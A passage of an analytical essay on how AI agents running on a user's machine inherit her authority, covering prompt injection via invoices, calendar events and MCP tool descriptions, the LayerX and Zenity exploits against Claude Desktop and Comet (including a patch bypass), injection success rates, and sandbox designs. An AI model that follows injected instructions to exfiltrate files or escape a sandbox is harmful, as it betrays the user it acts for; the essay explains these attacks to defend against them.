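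Part of the alternative survived in CORS, which, as Steen (2013) noted, leaves out cookies unless a script opts in to sending them. A draft standard also included a fully anonymous request, without even an origin, but later dropped it "due to lack of implementations and interest", according to a comment in Cobalt's *XMLHttpRequest* (2019), a browser test file. The World Wide Web Consortium last published the Uniform Messaging Policy in October 2014, with a notice that work on it had stopped.

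It would not have made local trust safe by itself. Rees observed that the remaining risk lay with resources protected only by a firewall or the caller's network address. Alice's notes server is one of these. A browser can strip cookies from a request, but the request still arrives over loopback, and the server checks nothing else. Leaving out the origin could even do harm, because a local service may mistake a request without an Origin header for one from a command-line tool. The server would have to require a token.

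### What capabilities cost

Miller and colleagues wrote their paper to answer common objections to capabilities, including the objection that nobody can take a capability back. They concede that this is literally true but describe a workaround that David Redell published in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file. She gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the file, and keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When she turns it off, Bob's capability stops working, as does any copy he gave to someone else. This works well, but Alice has to set up the forwarder before she lends access.

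They also deny that capabilities inevitably spread out of control. In the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. An operating system can therefore isolate an untrusted program by not connecting it to the others. Stachowiak was worried about tokens in web addresses, which lack this protection because anyone who sees one can copy it and send it anywhere.

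Referees rejected the paper, as Miller (2009) acknowledged, and a participant in a later mailing-list thread accused it of choosing examples that favour capabilities. Another complaint was that capabilities work for whoever holds them, so a system can't identify who is to blame for an action. Miller answered with Horton, a protocol he had helped design, which attaches an identity to each exchange.

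Adoption has been harder to solve than any of these. Hardy reported that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He concluded that capabilities had to be the foundation, and his company built the KeyKOS operating system on that principle. Few organisations will replace their operating system to fix a problem that most programmers haven't heard of. In the 2026 thread, Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of the Myths paper, wrote that software developers generally don't understand ambient authority, and that most security specialists don't either.

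Capabilities can also be awkward to use, even in Hardy's own example. Matt Rice noted in the same thread that source files often refer to other files by name, so a compiler needs more than the one file the user supplies. Alice could supply a capability for each file, which is tedious, or one for a whole folder. If she chooses the folder and one of the source files came from a stranger, the stranger can name any other file in it, which recreates Hardy's problem within that folder.

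### Matching permissions to purposes

Even a program with separate capabilities has to use each one for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues compare this to labelling each key with its purpose when you receive it. A program that ignores the labels and tries every key on every door can still become a confused deputy.

Sicking (2010), another critic of Uniform Messaging, predicted that because passing the right token to each request is a chore, web developers would write a helper function that adds the same security token to every address it receives. If one of those addresses came from a stranger, the function would add the token to that address too. The token would have become ambient authority again, this time inside the website's own code.

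Hardy's compiler could avoid this because separate pieces of its code write the statistics and the debugging output. A programmer can give each piece its own capability, and nothing a user types will swap them.

An AI agent's actions can't always be separated by whose request they serve. Suppose Alice asks her agent to check a supplier's invoice against her notes and reply with any questions. She gives it one capability to read the notes and another to write to that supplier. The invoice contains an instruction to include a copy of the notes in the reply. The agent can't write to anyone else, which limits the damage, but if it complies, it uses only permissions that Alice granted for this task. The model read her request and the invoice as a single text before choosing that reply, and the resulting tool call doesn't show which of them it serves.

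## When the agent itself follows a document's instructions

In prompt injection, an agent reads text that leads it to act for the text's author instead of the user. One example is the supplier's invoice containing a request for a copy of Alice's notes. Unlike the attacks on OpenClaw and AutoGen Studio, prompt injection doesn't require a stranger's script or a bug in the local service, and one sentence can be enough if the model acts on it.

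### How a document enters the model's context

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. This sequence is the model's context. When Alice asks her agent to summarise an invoice, the program builds the context by joining several texts, typically in this order:

1. the developer's instructions for the agent
2. descriptions of the available tools
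3. Alice's request
4. the model's own call to the tool that reads files
5. the text of the invoice

The model then produces whatever should come next, which may be another tool call. Any part of the context can influence it.

The program puts markers between the parts to show which came from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers also train models to distrust instructions that arrive inside a tool's result. This training makes a model much less likely to follow those instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Quotation marks could fix the litware.exe bug because that program split its input according to fixed rules, but a model has no separate step that sorts commands from data before it acts.

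A strict rule against following instructions in tool results would be hard to write, because those results are supposed to affect what an agent does. If an error message gives a file's new location, the agent should look there. If a booking site displays "Choose a date first", the agent should choose a date. It has to act on sentences like these and ignore others worded the same way.

Attackers can also forge the markers. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that software for running models on one's own hardware sometimes converts a marker typed as ordinary text into a real one. A web page could then appear to end halfway down, and the rest could look like an instruction from the developer. OpenClaw removes such strings from outside text and encloses the text in its own boundary markers. This prevents one kind of forgery, but an attacker can still write something persuasive between the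 markers.

Web pages make the problem worse because they have many authors. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a finding that 92% of pages include third-party content. In a browser, what a piece of content can do depends on its type and origin, so a paragraph in an advertisement can't submit a form, whatever its wording. Agents usually receive the page as a screenshot or plain text, in which the advertisement and the shop's checkout button are both just words. The advertisement's wording may therefore lead the agent to submit the form.

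### The invoice and the tax return

Suppose Alice's agent runs on her laptop under her account and uses two local MCP servers, one for files and one for email. The email server's developer has read about every attack described so far, so the server listens only on 127.0.0.1, checks the Host and Origin headers, and requires a long random token that Alice has given to her agent.

A stranger sends Alice an invoice. The stranger has added an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, to send last year's tax return to `records@attacker.com` so that the supplier can verify her details.

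1. Alice types "Summarise invoice.pdf".
2. The model outputs a call to read the file. The operating system allows this because the file server runs under Alice's account. The program adds the invoice's text, including the white letters, to the context.
3. The model outputs a call to find and read `tax-return-2025.pdf`. The operating system applies the same test and allows this too.
4. The model outputs a call to send an email to `records@attacker.com` with the tax return attached. The program passes the call to the email server.
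5. The email server checks the caller and sends the message through Alice's email account.
6. The model writes the summary. Alice learns that she owes £420 and closes the window.

At step 5, everyone who checks the request gets a correct answer.

| What is checked | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The request came over loopback | Pass |
| Host header | `localhost:7000`, the server's own name | Pass |
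| Origin header | None, because the caller isn't a browser | Pass |
| Token | The one Alice gave her agent | Pass |
| Login at the email provider | Alice's account, from her usual laptop | Pass |

These checks establish who is calling, and the caller really is Alice's agent, so a longer token or a stricter Host check would make no difference. Moving the email server to a remote machine wouldn't help either, however strong its login system, as long as Alice's agent could still log in. The first two premises of local trust are true here, as they were with the browser. The third, that the program acts only on the user's instructions, became false when the agent read the invoice.

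Hardy's compiler had two sets of permissions that someone could have told apart, but Alice's agent has only hers. She might well have wanted it to use them to email a tax return to her accountant.

### Why an agent can't label its requests

A browser knows which site each script came from, so it can fill in the Origin header truthfully. An agent's program has equally good information about what goes into the model. It knows that Alice typed one passage and that another came from `invoice.pdf`. But it can't tell which passage a given output came from. If *u* is Alice's request, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents the agent has read, and *f* is the model, then a tool call *a* is

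*a* = *f*(*u*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

A browser can name one origin for a request because one origin's code made it. The call *a* depends on everything in the brackets.

A developer can detect that the invoice influenced a call by removing it from the context and running the model again, but users often want documents to influence calls. Without the invoice, the agent wouldn't send the tax return. If Alice had asked the agent to pay the invoice, removing it would also prevent the payment, because the amount and account number come from the invoice.

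Asking the model who requested the email is no better. Its answer is another output of *f*, computed from the same text, and the attacker can add to that text that the user has already approved the transfer. A header based on the model's answer would be about as reliable as the caller names that OpenClaw's gateway accepted, which let a web page identify itself as a command-line tool.

The browser's header also has limits. It identifies a site, not a person, and Tyler Close's printing example showed how an honest site can pass on somebody else's choice. Third-party scripts can also add content to a page as though the site had written it. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that standard browser attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A server can still rely on the header to identify the site. An agent's program, by contrast, can truthfully attach at most a list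 of what the model had read before making the request, and that list would be the same for the stolen tax return and for an honest reply to the supplier.

### When following the document is the job

The invoice is an easy case because a user who asks for a summary doesn't want the agent to email a tax return. In other cases, the user does want the agent to follow instructions that a stranger wrote.

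Alice might download a guide to setting up her printer and tell the agent, "Do what this document says." An agent that never took instructions from documents couldn't help her with this. OpenClaw's documentation lists a request to read a file and do exactly what it says as a red flag. That is sensible when the request comes in a message from someone else, but Alice is delegating an ordinary chore. She still hasn't agreed to everything in the guide, and wouldn't want the agent to follow a step that sent her tax return to the manufacturer. The agent has to work out what she would accept from the purpose of the task. It can't decide this just from who wrote the guide, because a stranger wrote the useful steps too.

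A software project's README file is similar. Suppose Alice copies a project from the internet, and its README includes an instruction to run `make install`. Whether the agent should follow it depends on her request. If she asks what the project does, the agent should treat the instruction as information. If she asks it to get the project working, it should probably run the command. Once it does, the project's code can do anything her account allows, so an attacker who wrote the code doesn't need to plant instructions in the README. Confining what the build can do is therefore more important than reading the README with suspicion.

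Alice's own notes can also contain instructions she didn't write. Last spring she pasted in an article from a website, and the article contains an instruction addressed to AI agents. The operating system's records still attribute the whole file to Alice, because she created it, it is in her folder, and her text editor saved it. She may not remember the paste herself. The agent can't simply ignore instructions in her notes, because she may also keep real ones there, such as "always copy Bob in on invoices". An attacker could also create this situation on purpose by getting the agent to save his text in her notes, so that it later reads the text as hers.

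### Instructions in a tool's description

An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the agent's program puts these descriptions into the model's context when it connects to the server. The model has to follow them to some extent, since they explain when to use a tool and what values it takes. A malicious server can use them to deliver other instructions before the agent calls any of its tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* demonstrated this with a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. According to its description, the machine ran an unusual operating system on which every command had to begin with a certain prefix. The prefix was really a command that changes the permissions on the user's home directory. In the company's tests, Claude Desktop and other applications added it to commands they sent through other tools.

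Asking users to approve each tool call doesn't prevent this, because the malicious tool never has to be called. The user sees a request to run a command through a tool she trusts, with something technical added at the start of the command. Trail of Bits points out that people often ask an AI for help with things they don't know well, which makes it hard for them to notice a harmful addition.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes two more attacks, based on work by Invariant Labs. In the first, a tool that adds two numbers also takes a "sidenote" as input, and its description tells the model to fill this with the contents of a private configuration file. In the second, a server offers a harmless fact-of-the-day tool, then replaces its description with one that tells the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and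 include earlier messages. A long run of spaces pushes the stolen text past the edge of the window where the user approves the call.

Some of these attacks give the attacker no new access, which is Raymond Chen's "airtight hatchway" objection. If Alice installs a malicious server on her laptop and nothing confines it, the server can read her configuration file directly, without asking a model to put it in a sidenote. The description does give the attacker new access when the server runs in a sandbox or on another machine. The server can't open Alice's files from there, but her agent can, and the description may lead it to do so. The attack can also begin with a legitimate server. Willison suggests that an incoming WhatsApp message could contain much the same instructions, in which case the attacker needs only Alice's phone number.

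### Running the model on the laptop

Some people run the model itself on their own computer. This protects privacy, since the text of the invoice doesn't have to go to a company's servers. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the local model receives the same white letters in the same context, and the agent can still use the email tool to send out the tax return.

A local model may be easier to fool. Models that fit on a laptop tend to be small, and OpenClaw warns that smaller models are more susceptible to instruction hijacking. It advises against using them for agents that have tools or read untrusted mail. The forged markers described earlier are also mainly a problem for self-hosted models, because OpenAI and Anthropic already clean the text they receive, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

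### How often injected instructions succeed

The best models have become much harder to hijack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test of Anthropic's own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this result from the company's system card, the safety document published with a model. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently those in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

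OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 was better at resisting direct injection, in which the attacker talks to the model directly. Given its results on indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in something the model reads, such as the invoice, an agent's security still depended on its permissions.

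| Model or agent | Test | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 100 attempts per environment, model alone | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
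| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest, 41 scenarios | The agent also had to hide the action | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public contest, 41 scenarios | The agent also had to hide the action | 8.5% |
| Conventional web agent | 1,091 real pages | Attacks that got past the planner | 73.1% |

The browser figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, whose adaptive attacker could adjust its text after each failure. Improved safeguards in the software around the model cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% without a change of model, and cut Sonnet 4.5's from 13.8% to 1.9%. The public contest, which OpenClaw's documentation cites, recorded 272,000 attacks. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so it left out attacks that worked but that the user could have noticed. The last row, from Iqbal's experiments, measures whether the attacker's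 step got through a planner that read the whole page at once, which happens before a theft is completed.

These rates therefore can't be compared directly, and companies also differ in what they publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents for the leading models. Anthropic tested injection in four settings and reported how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on connectors (links to outside services such as email). Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

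The number of attempts makes a big difference. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some scenarios may be impossible to exploit. But even if each attempt has a low success rate, a determined attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of succeeding. Seeing no successes in the 129 browser scenarios would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, but attackers don't pick their methods at random.

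Attackers can also practise in private. The researchers who attacked Perplexity's Comet browser created accounts for the attacker and the victim, then rewrote their calendar invitation until it worked reliably. An attacker who did the same would need to send the real victim only one invitation, and the failed attempts would never reach Alice's email program. OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. In a statement quoted by Iqbal, OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

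With a current frontier model, Alice's agent would probably ignore the crude sentence at the bottom of the invoice. This progress makes an agent's mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help the email server determine whether a particular request is a mistake.

### A calendar event that runs code

In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported that a Google Calendar entry could cause code to run on a computer with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes the app's extensions, which are local MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. Unlike Chrome extensions, which run in a sandbox, these extensions have access to the rest of the computer.

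LayerX used one tool that read the calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that could run commands.

1. Someone adds an event called "Task Management" to the user's calendar. Its description contains instructions to download code from a GitHub repository and run the project's make file.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events "and then take care of it for me."
3. Claude reads the event and passes the instructions to Desktop Commander.
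4. Desktop Commander downloads the code and runs it without asking the user to confirm.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what permissions to grant. A spokesperson added that the user in this scenario must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts.

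The two accounts are compatible. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic says this was because the user had turned the prompts off. "Zero-click" is accurate for the day of the attack but omits the user's earlier clicks that made it possible. LayerX also refers to "full system privileges", whereas Anthropic says that the servers have the user's permissions. This difference gives Alice little protection, since her own permissions cover all her files.

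This injection is unusual because LayerX hid nothing. The event listed two tasks, and the user had asked Claude to take care of her events. If she had written the entry herself as a reminder to build the project, Claude would have done what she wanted. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken her request to be about scheduling conflicts. Most probably would, though a programmer's assistant might not. The important missing fact was who had written the event, because other people can add events to a calendar by sending invitations. Google Calendar records who organised an event, so Claude could have stopped to check.

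The problem extends beyond Anthropic. A month earlier, researchers at the company Miggo showed that calendar invitations could get Google's Gemini to leak private data, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*.

### How Comet read local files

Perplexity responded differently to a similar report about Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. Like other browsers, Comet can display files from the disk if the user enters an address beginning with `file:`, and its agent could open these addresses too. In *PerplexedBrowser*, the security company Zenity Labs describes how its researchers used this to steal a file through a calendar invitation.

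1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. The description starts with ordinary details, followed by many blank lines and then the attacker's instructions.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting, and its agent reads the whole description. At the bottom is a fake button, written in the form Comet uses for real ones, and a fake reminder in a format that Comet uses for its own internal notes. The reminder claims that the normal "Yes" button is broken and that accepting the meeting involves opening links and files.
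3. The agent follows the fake button to the attacker's website. The instructions there are in Hebrew, which the researchers found more likely to get past Comet's safeguards.
4. A button on the site leads to a `file:` address. The site presents the next part as a treasure hunt, and the agent searches the user's folders and opens a file of passwords (dummy ones, in the demonstration).
5. The agent puts the file's contents into a web address on the attacker's site and opens it, which delivers them to the attacker.

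In one version, Comet warned the user after the data had gone. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

The agent followed the attacker's instructions and used the user's authority to read a local file and pass its contents to the web. Browser makers had spent years stopping web pages from reading local files, but those protections didn't prevent this because the agent read the file for the attacker's page.

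Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. In January 2026, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening `file:` addresses, regardless of the model's output. Within four days, Zenity bypassed the fix by putting `view-source:` in front of the address. Perplexity issued a second patch, which Zenity confirmed on 13 February. Zenity (2026) announced the findings in March as part of a family of flaws in agentic browsers from several companies.

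Perplexity could have argued, as Anthropic did, that the user had installed the agent and asked it to act. But Perplexity could remove its agent's ability to browse the disk with little loss to users, who rarely need a web agent for that and can still open the files themselves. Desktop Commander doesn't have a similar option, because running commands is the reason people install it.

### OpenClaw's published policy

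OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists findings that its developers close without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass." The same page tells users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could do. It explains that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them.

This is a coherent position, and it resembles Microsoft's treatment of User Account Control. OpenClaw doesn't call the model's judgement a security boundary, so its developers learn nothing new from another demonstration that someone can fool the model. If the fooled model can get past a real restriction, that does count as a vulnerability. In an advisory that OSV reproduces, OpenClaw rated a flaw that let the agent change protected settings in the gateway's configuration as high severity, because the model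 "is not a trusted principal". Version 2026.4.23 replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones.

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, and its sandbox is off. A hostile sentence in an email can therefore lead the agent to run a command without bypassing any policy, login or sandbox. As a result, fewer attacks qualify as vulnerabilities when the set-up is more permissive. OpenClaw calls the missing approval prompts a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. But its page on prompt injection warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, the emails and web pages it reads can contain hostile instructions.

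OpenClaw's public trust page lists malicious content in emails and documents among known attacks and includes the sentence "Nothing is out of scope." In context, that sentence seems to be about which OpenClaw software the security program covers. Still, a researcher with a new injection could reasonably expect a different answer from the one in the policy.

### What the user agreed to

Anthropic's defence is strongest when it rests on user choice. Nobody has to install a tool that runs commands, and people who do usually want it to work without constant interruptions. If the user was offered a prompt before each command and switched it off, the vendor respected her decision about her own computer. If the tool kept asking, users would soon approve everything. The vendors' usual argument about malware also applies to malicious extensions.

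But a stranger who writes a calendar event differs from an extension's author, and Raymond Chen's questions show how. The attacker is someone who can send Alice an invitation, the victim is Alice, and the attacker has gained the ability to run code on a machine he previously couldn't access. By that test the flaw is real, even though Alice chose every program involved. She agreed to let Desktop Commander run commands, but not to let the people who send her invitations choose them. The Chrome team's policy on AI features supports the same conclusion.

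Anthropic's best answer would be that an agent that reads a calendar and acts on it can't avoid sometimes acting on what other people put there, and that no prompt can show who wrote an instruction if the agent can't tell. On this view, someone who connects an agent to her calendar and lets it run commands without asking her has accepted a foreseeable risk, much as she does when she installs other people's software. Anthropic made that comparison when it recommended the same caution for both.

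The comparison works only if the user can see what she is accepting, and the risk here comes from a combination of tools. Alice might install Desktop Commander in March, when she is the only person giving Claude instructions, and turn off its permission prompts after a week of sensible requests. In June she connects her calendar, which looks harmless because it only reads appointments. Neither decision was careless, but together they let anyone who can send her an invitation try to run commands on her laptop. A permission screen that describes one tool at a time wouldn't show this risk. The vendor's software can detect both tools when she connects the second, so it could display a one-sentence warning.

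A warning would make Alice's consent more meaningful, and a user who read it and carried on would bear more of the responsibility. Roy Paz of LayerX called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each part of an AI tool. Dividing the work is reasonable, but Alice can't spot white text on a white page. Perplexity's eventual fix removed the agent's access to local files, so the treasure hunt would fail even if Alice missed the hidden text and the model tried to follow it.

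## Giving the agent its own account and sandbox

Perplexity kept its agent away from local files by changing one browser. An operating system can enforce a similar limit on any agent, provided it can tell the agent from the user. So far, Alice's agent has run under her account, so it could open any file she could. The alternative is to make the agent a separate principal, meaning a party with its own identity and permissions, and have the operating system block anything those permissions don't allow. An attacker who fooled the model would then gain less, because the agent could open only the files its own account has access to.

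### A second account on the laptop

On a shared computer, the operating system already keeps Bob's programs out of Alice's private files. Alice can use the same mechanism by creating an account called `alice-agent` and running the agent under it. She then shares particular folders with that account, such as one for invoices, and can make them read-only for the agent.

Android gives each app its own user ID, so a game can't open a banking app's private files. macOS runs all of Alice's programs under her account but asks her before an app reads her Documents folder or controls another app. These prompts work less well for an agent she starts from the command line, because macOS normally treats such a program as part of the app that launched it. If Alice once gave Terminal access to the whole disk for a backup script, an agent she starts in Terminal has that access too.

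Microsoft began testing separate accounts for agents on Windows in late 2025. Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks and types in other programs, runs under an agent account in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a user who tries to shut down the computer during a Copilot task may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

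In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft commits to defending the workspace's boundaries under its servicing criteria. A flaw that let the agent access files Alice had withheld could therefore qualify for a security update. Developers who rely on the loopback address have no such commitment.

In the preview, an agent could get access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds asked the user first and offered "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, but the choice covered all six folders together. If Alice's invoices were in Downloads and her tax return was in Documents, an agent that could read the invoices could also read the tax return.

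As of December 2025, the feature was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft warned that malicious text in a document could still override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

### Containers and virtual machines

A developer who wants tighter limits on one piece of code than on the whole agent can run that code in a container or a virtual machine. A container runs a program on the computer's own operating system but gives it access only to chosen files and connections. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so it is usually harder to escape than a container.

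Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let developers write one set of rules and apply it through different kinds of isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out these options, some of them still planned at the time:

| Option | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits on which files and sites a process can reach | Code that a model has just written |
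| Session isolation | A separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks that run alongside the user's work |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | Sensitive data or untrusted code |
| Cloud PC | A different computer | Agents that a company manages centrally |

GitHub's command-line coding agent uses the first option, and OpenClaw can run its gateway on Windows with MXC.

MXC became generally available in October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent needs to edit the site's code and read the server's configuration, but it may try to change the configuration as a shortcut. The container blocks that change, and the agent can't rewrite the rules because they are stored outside its control. No attacker is involved in this example, so the same limits also protect users from an agent's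 own mistakes.

It is less clear how well MXC would resist a determined attacker. During the preview, Microsoft warned on the project's GitHub page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to a developer's public notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* (2026), Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release, without changing the underlying isolation methods. The micro-VMs were still experimental. They are meant for riskier work, partly because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, as Microsoft acknowledges. The delay they add seems small, since the project's documentation gives a start-up time of about a tenth of a second for one type.

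Other parts of the plan were also unfinished in October. Microsoft promised that its identity service, Entra, would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that central controls for company administrators were still to come. Not every agent gets its own account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, where Windows can tag the processes it starts. A tag helps an investigator find out which program deleted a file, but doesn't prevent the deletion.

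### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands in a sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and available on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux. In the sandbox, a command can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. Even in the project's folder, it can't change the files that control Claude Code, because changing them could give it more access. By default, it can still read almost the entire disk, including files that contain passwords.

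The network rules are stricter and start with an empty list of permitted sites. Suppose a command tries to fetch something from attacker.com:

1. The operating system blocks a direct connection. The command has to go through a proxy, a program on Alice's machine that forwards permitted traffic.
2. The proxy looks for attacker.com in the list of permitted sites and doesn't find it.
3. In the ordinary mode, Claude Code asks Alice whether to allow the connection. She can also choose a setting that refuses all unlisted sites without asking.
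4. If she allows it, the proxy looks up the site's numeric address and refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as 127.0.0.1.

The last step stops an outside name from leading the command to a service on Alice's own machine, as happens in DNS rebinding.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The invoice attack used local MCP servers for both files and email, so this sandbox would not have protected Alice's tax return. She would have had to run Claude Code and its servers together inside a container or virtual machine.

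A similar problem would arise if the agent had its own account but the file server still ran under Alice's. The agent couldn't open the tax return itself, but it could have the server read it, making the server a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Windows tries to avoid this by running registered MCP servers inside the agent workspace by default. Microsoft also put a proxy between agents and these servers to handle consent and keep records.

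### Passwords for loopback services

Separate accounts don't stop programs from reaching each other over loopback, as Meta's Android apps showed. An agent running as `alice-agent` could likewise query Alice's notes server if the server didn't require a password.

Sandboxes can have the same gap. By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct connections to servers that Alice has started outside it. On macOS, she can lift this restriction to let the agent test a website running on her laptop, but the setting opens every port on localhost. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then use a service without authentication, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox.

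Every loopback service that holds private data or can make changes should therefore authenticate its callers, as Microsoft recommended after AutoJack. The service can store a random token in a file that only Alice's account can read, so an agent with its own account can't get the token. If Alice wants the agent to use the service, she can give it a different token with fewer rights.

The token has to be long and random. A token of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker would have to try half of them on average. At the 300 guesses a second of the OpenClaw attack, that would take:

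2¹²⁷ ÷ 300 ≈ 5.7 × 10³⁵ seconds, or about 1.8 × 10²⁸ years

A service on Linux or macOS can also avoid network ports by using a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file. The operating system can restrict which accounts open the socket and identify the calling account to the service, and web pages can't connect to it. But a sandbox has to restrict these sockets too. For example, Anthropic notes that a command that can access the socket of Docker, a popular container program, effectively controls the host.

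### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Agents also need credentials for remote services. Suppose Alice stores her GitHub token where the agent's commands can read it. An injected instruction could get the agent to run a command that sends the token to attacker.com.

Claude Code can hide the token from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder. When a command sends a request to GitHub, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. If the command sends the placeholder to attacker.com, the attacker gets a useless string. To make the replacement, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting.

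Hiding the token prevents theft but not misuse. A command that can't read the token can still send GitHub a request to delete one of Alice's projects, and the proxy will add the real token. Giving the agent its own GitHub account with access to a single project is safer. GitHub's records would then show which actions were the agent's, and Alice could cancel its access without changing her own password.

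The same goes for email. If the agent has its own address, it can't search Alice's old messages, and recipients can see that she didn't write to them herself. A separate address is less convenient because a supplier might ignore an unfamiliar sender, and Alice would have to forward anything the agent needed to see.

Companies face this choice on a larger scale. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) discusses Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft built to help keep cloud services running. Permanent credentials let an agent work without waiting for anyone but increase the risk, while human review makes it safer but less autonomous. Microsoft compromised by putting the controls in the software around the model.

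### Why people loosen the limits

A sandbox strict enough to prevent every theft would also prevent much of the work people install agents to do. For example, an agent has to open Alice's tax return to help with her taxes, and it has to send email to answer her suppliers.

Few tasks need everything at once, though. Alice can share her tax folder while she prepares her return and withdraw it afterwards. This works when she knows which files a task requires, but she may be asking the agent because she doesn't know where things are. For software tools, MXC has an audit mode that records which resources a tool uses and produces a matching set of rules. The sandbox is off during the recording, so developers should use this mode only with tools they trust. It also suits a build tool that repeats the same work better than an assistant whose tasks keep changing.

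If the agent asked Alice about each action, she would soon pay less attention to the requests, a problem Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". A sandbox can reduce the number of requests, because Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking about each one.

Some common tools, including Docker and most database clients, don't work inside the sandbox. The documented remedy is to exclude them, and an excluded command runs with Alice's full access. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If Alice has already approved every command that begins with `curl`, a download tool, that approval covers the retry too, though she may have meant only to avoid repeated questions about downloads.

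Stricter settings from Anthropic let Alice forbid these retries and make Claude Code refuse to start if the sandbox isn't available, instead of running commands unprotected as it does by default. A company can lock these settings and the list of permitted sites on its employees' laptops. At home, Alice is her own administrator and can undo any restriction she finds inconvenient. A sandbox with a few exceptions still contains the other commands, but a hijacked agent may find the exceptions.

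### What can still get out

An attacker can also steal data through a permitted site. Suppose Alice allows github.com so that her agent can download code. The attacker could open a GitHub account and include an upload token for it in his injected text. The proxy checks only the domain name, so it would allow the upload. Anthropic therefore warns against permitting such broad domains. It adds that a program might reach an unlisted site by giving the proxy a permitted name and putting a different one inside the encrypted request.

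A proxy that decrypts traffic could inspect the request and allow uploads only to Alice's own projects. But someone would have to write such rules for every permitted site, and they are harder to write for email, where sending things to new people is normal.

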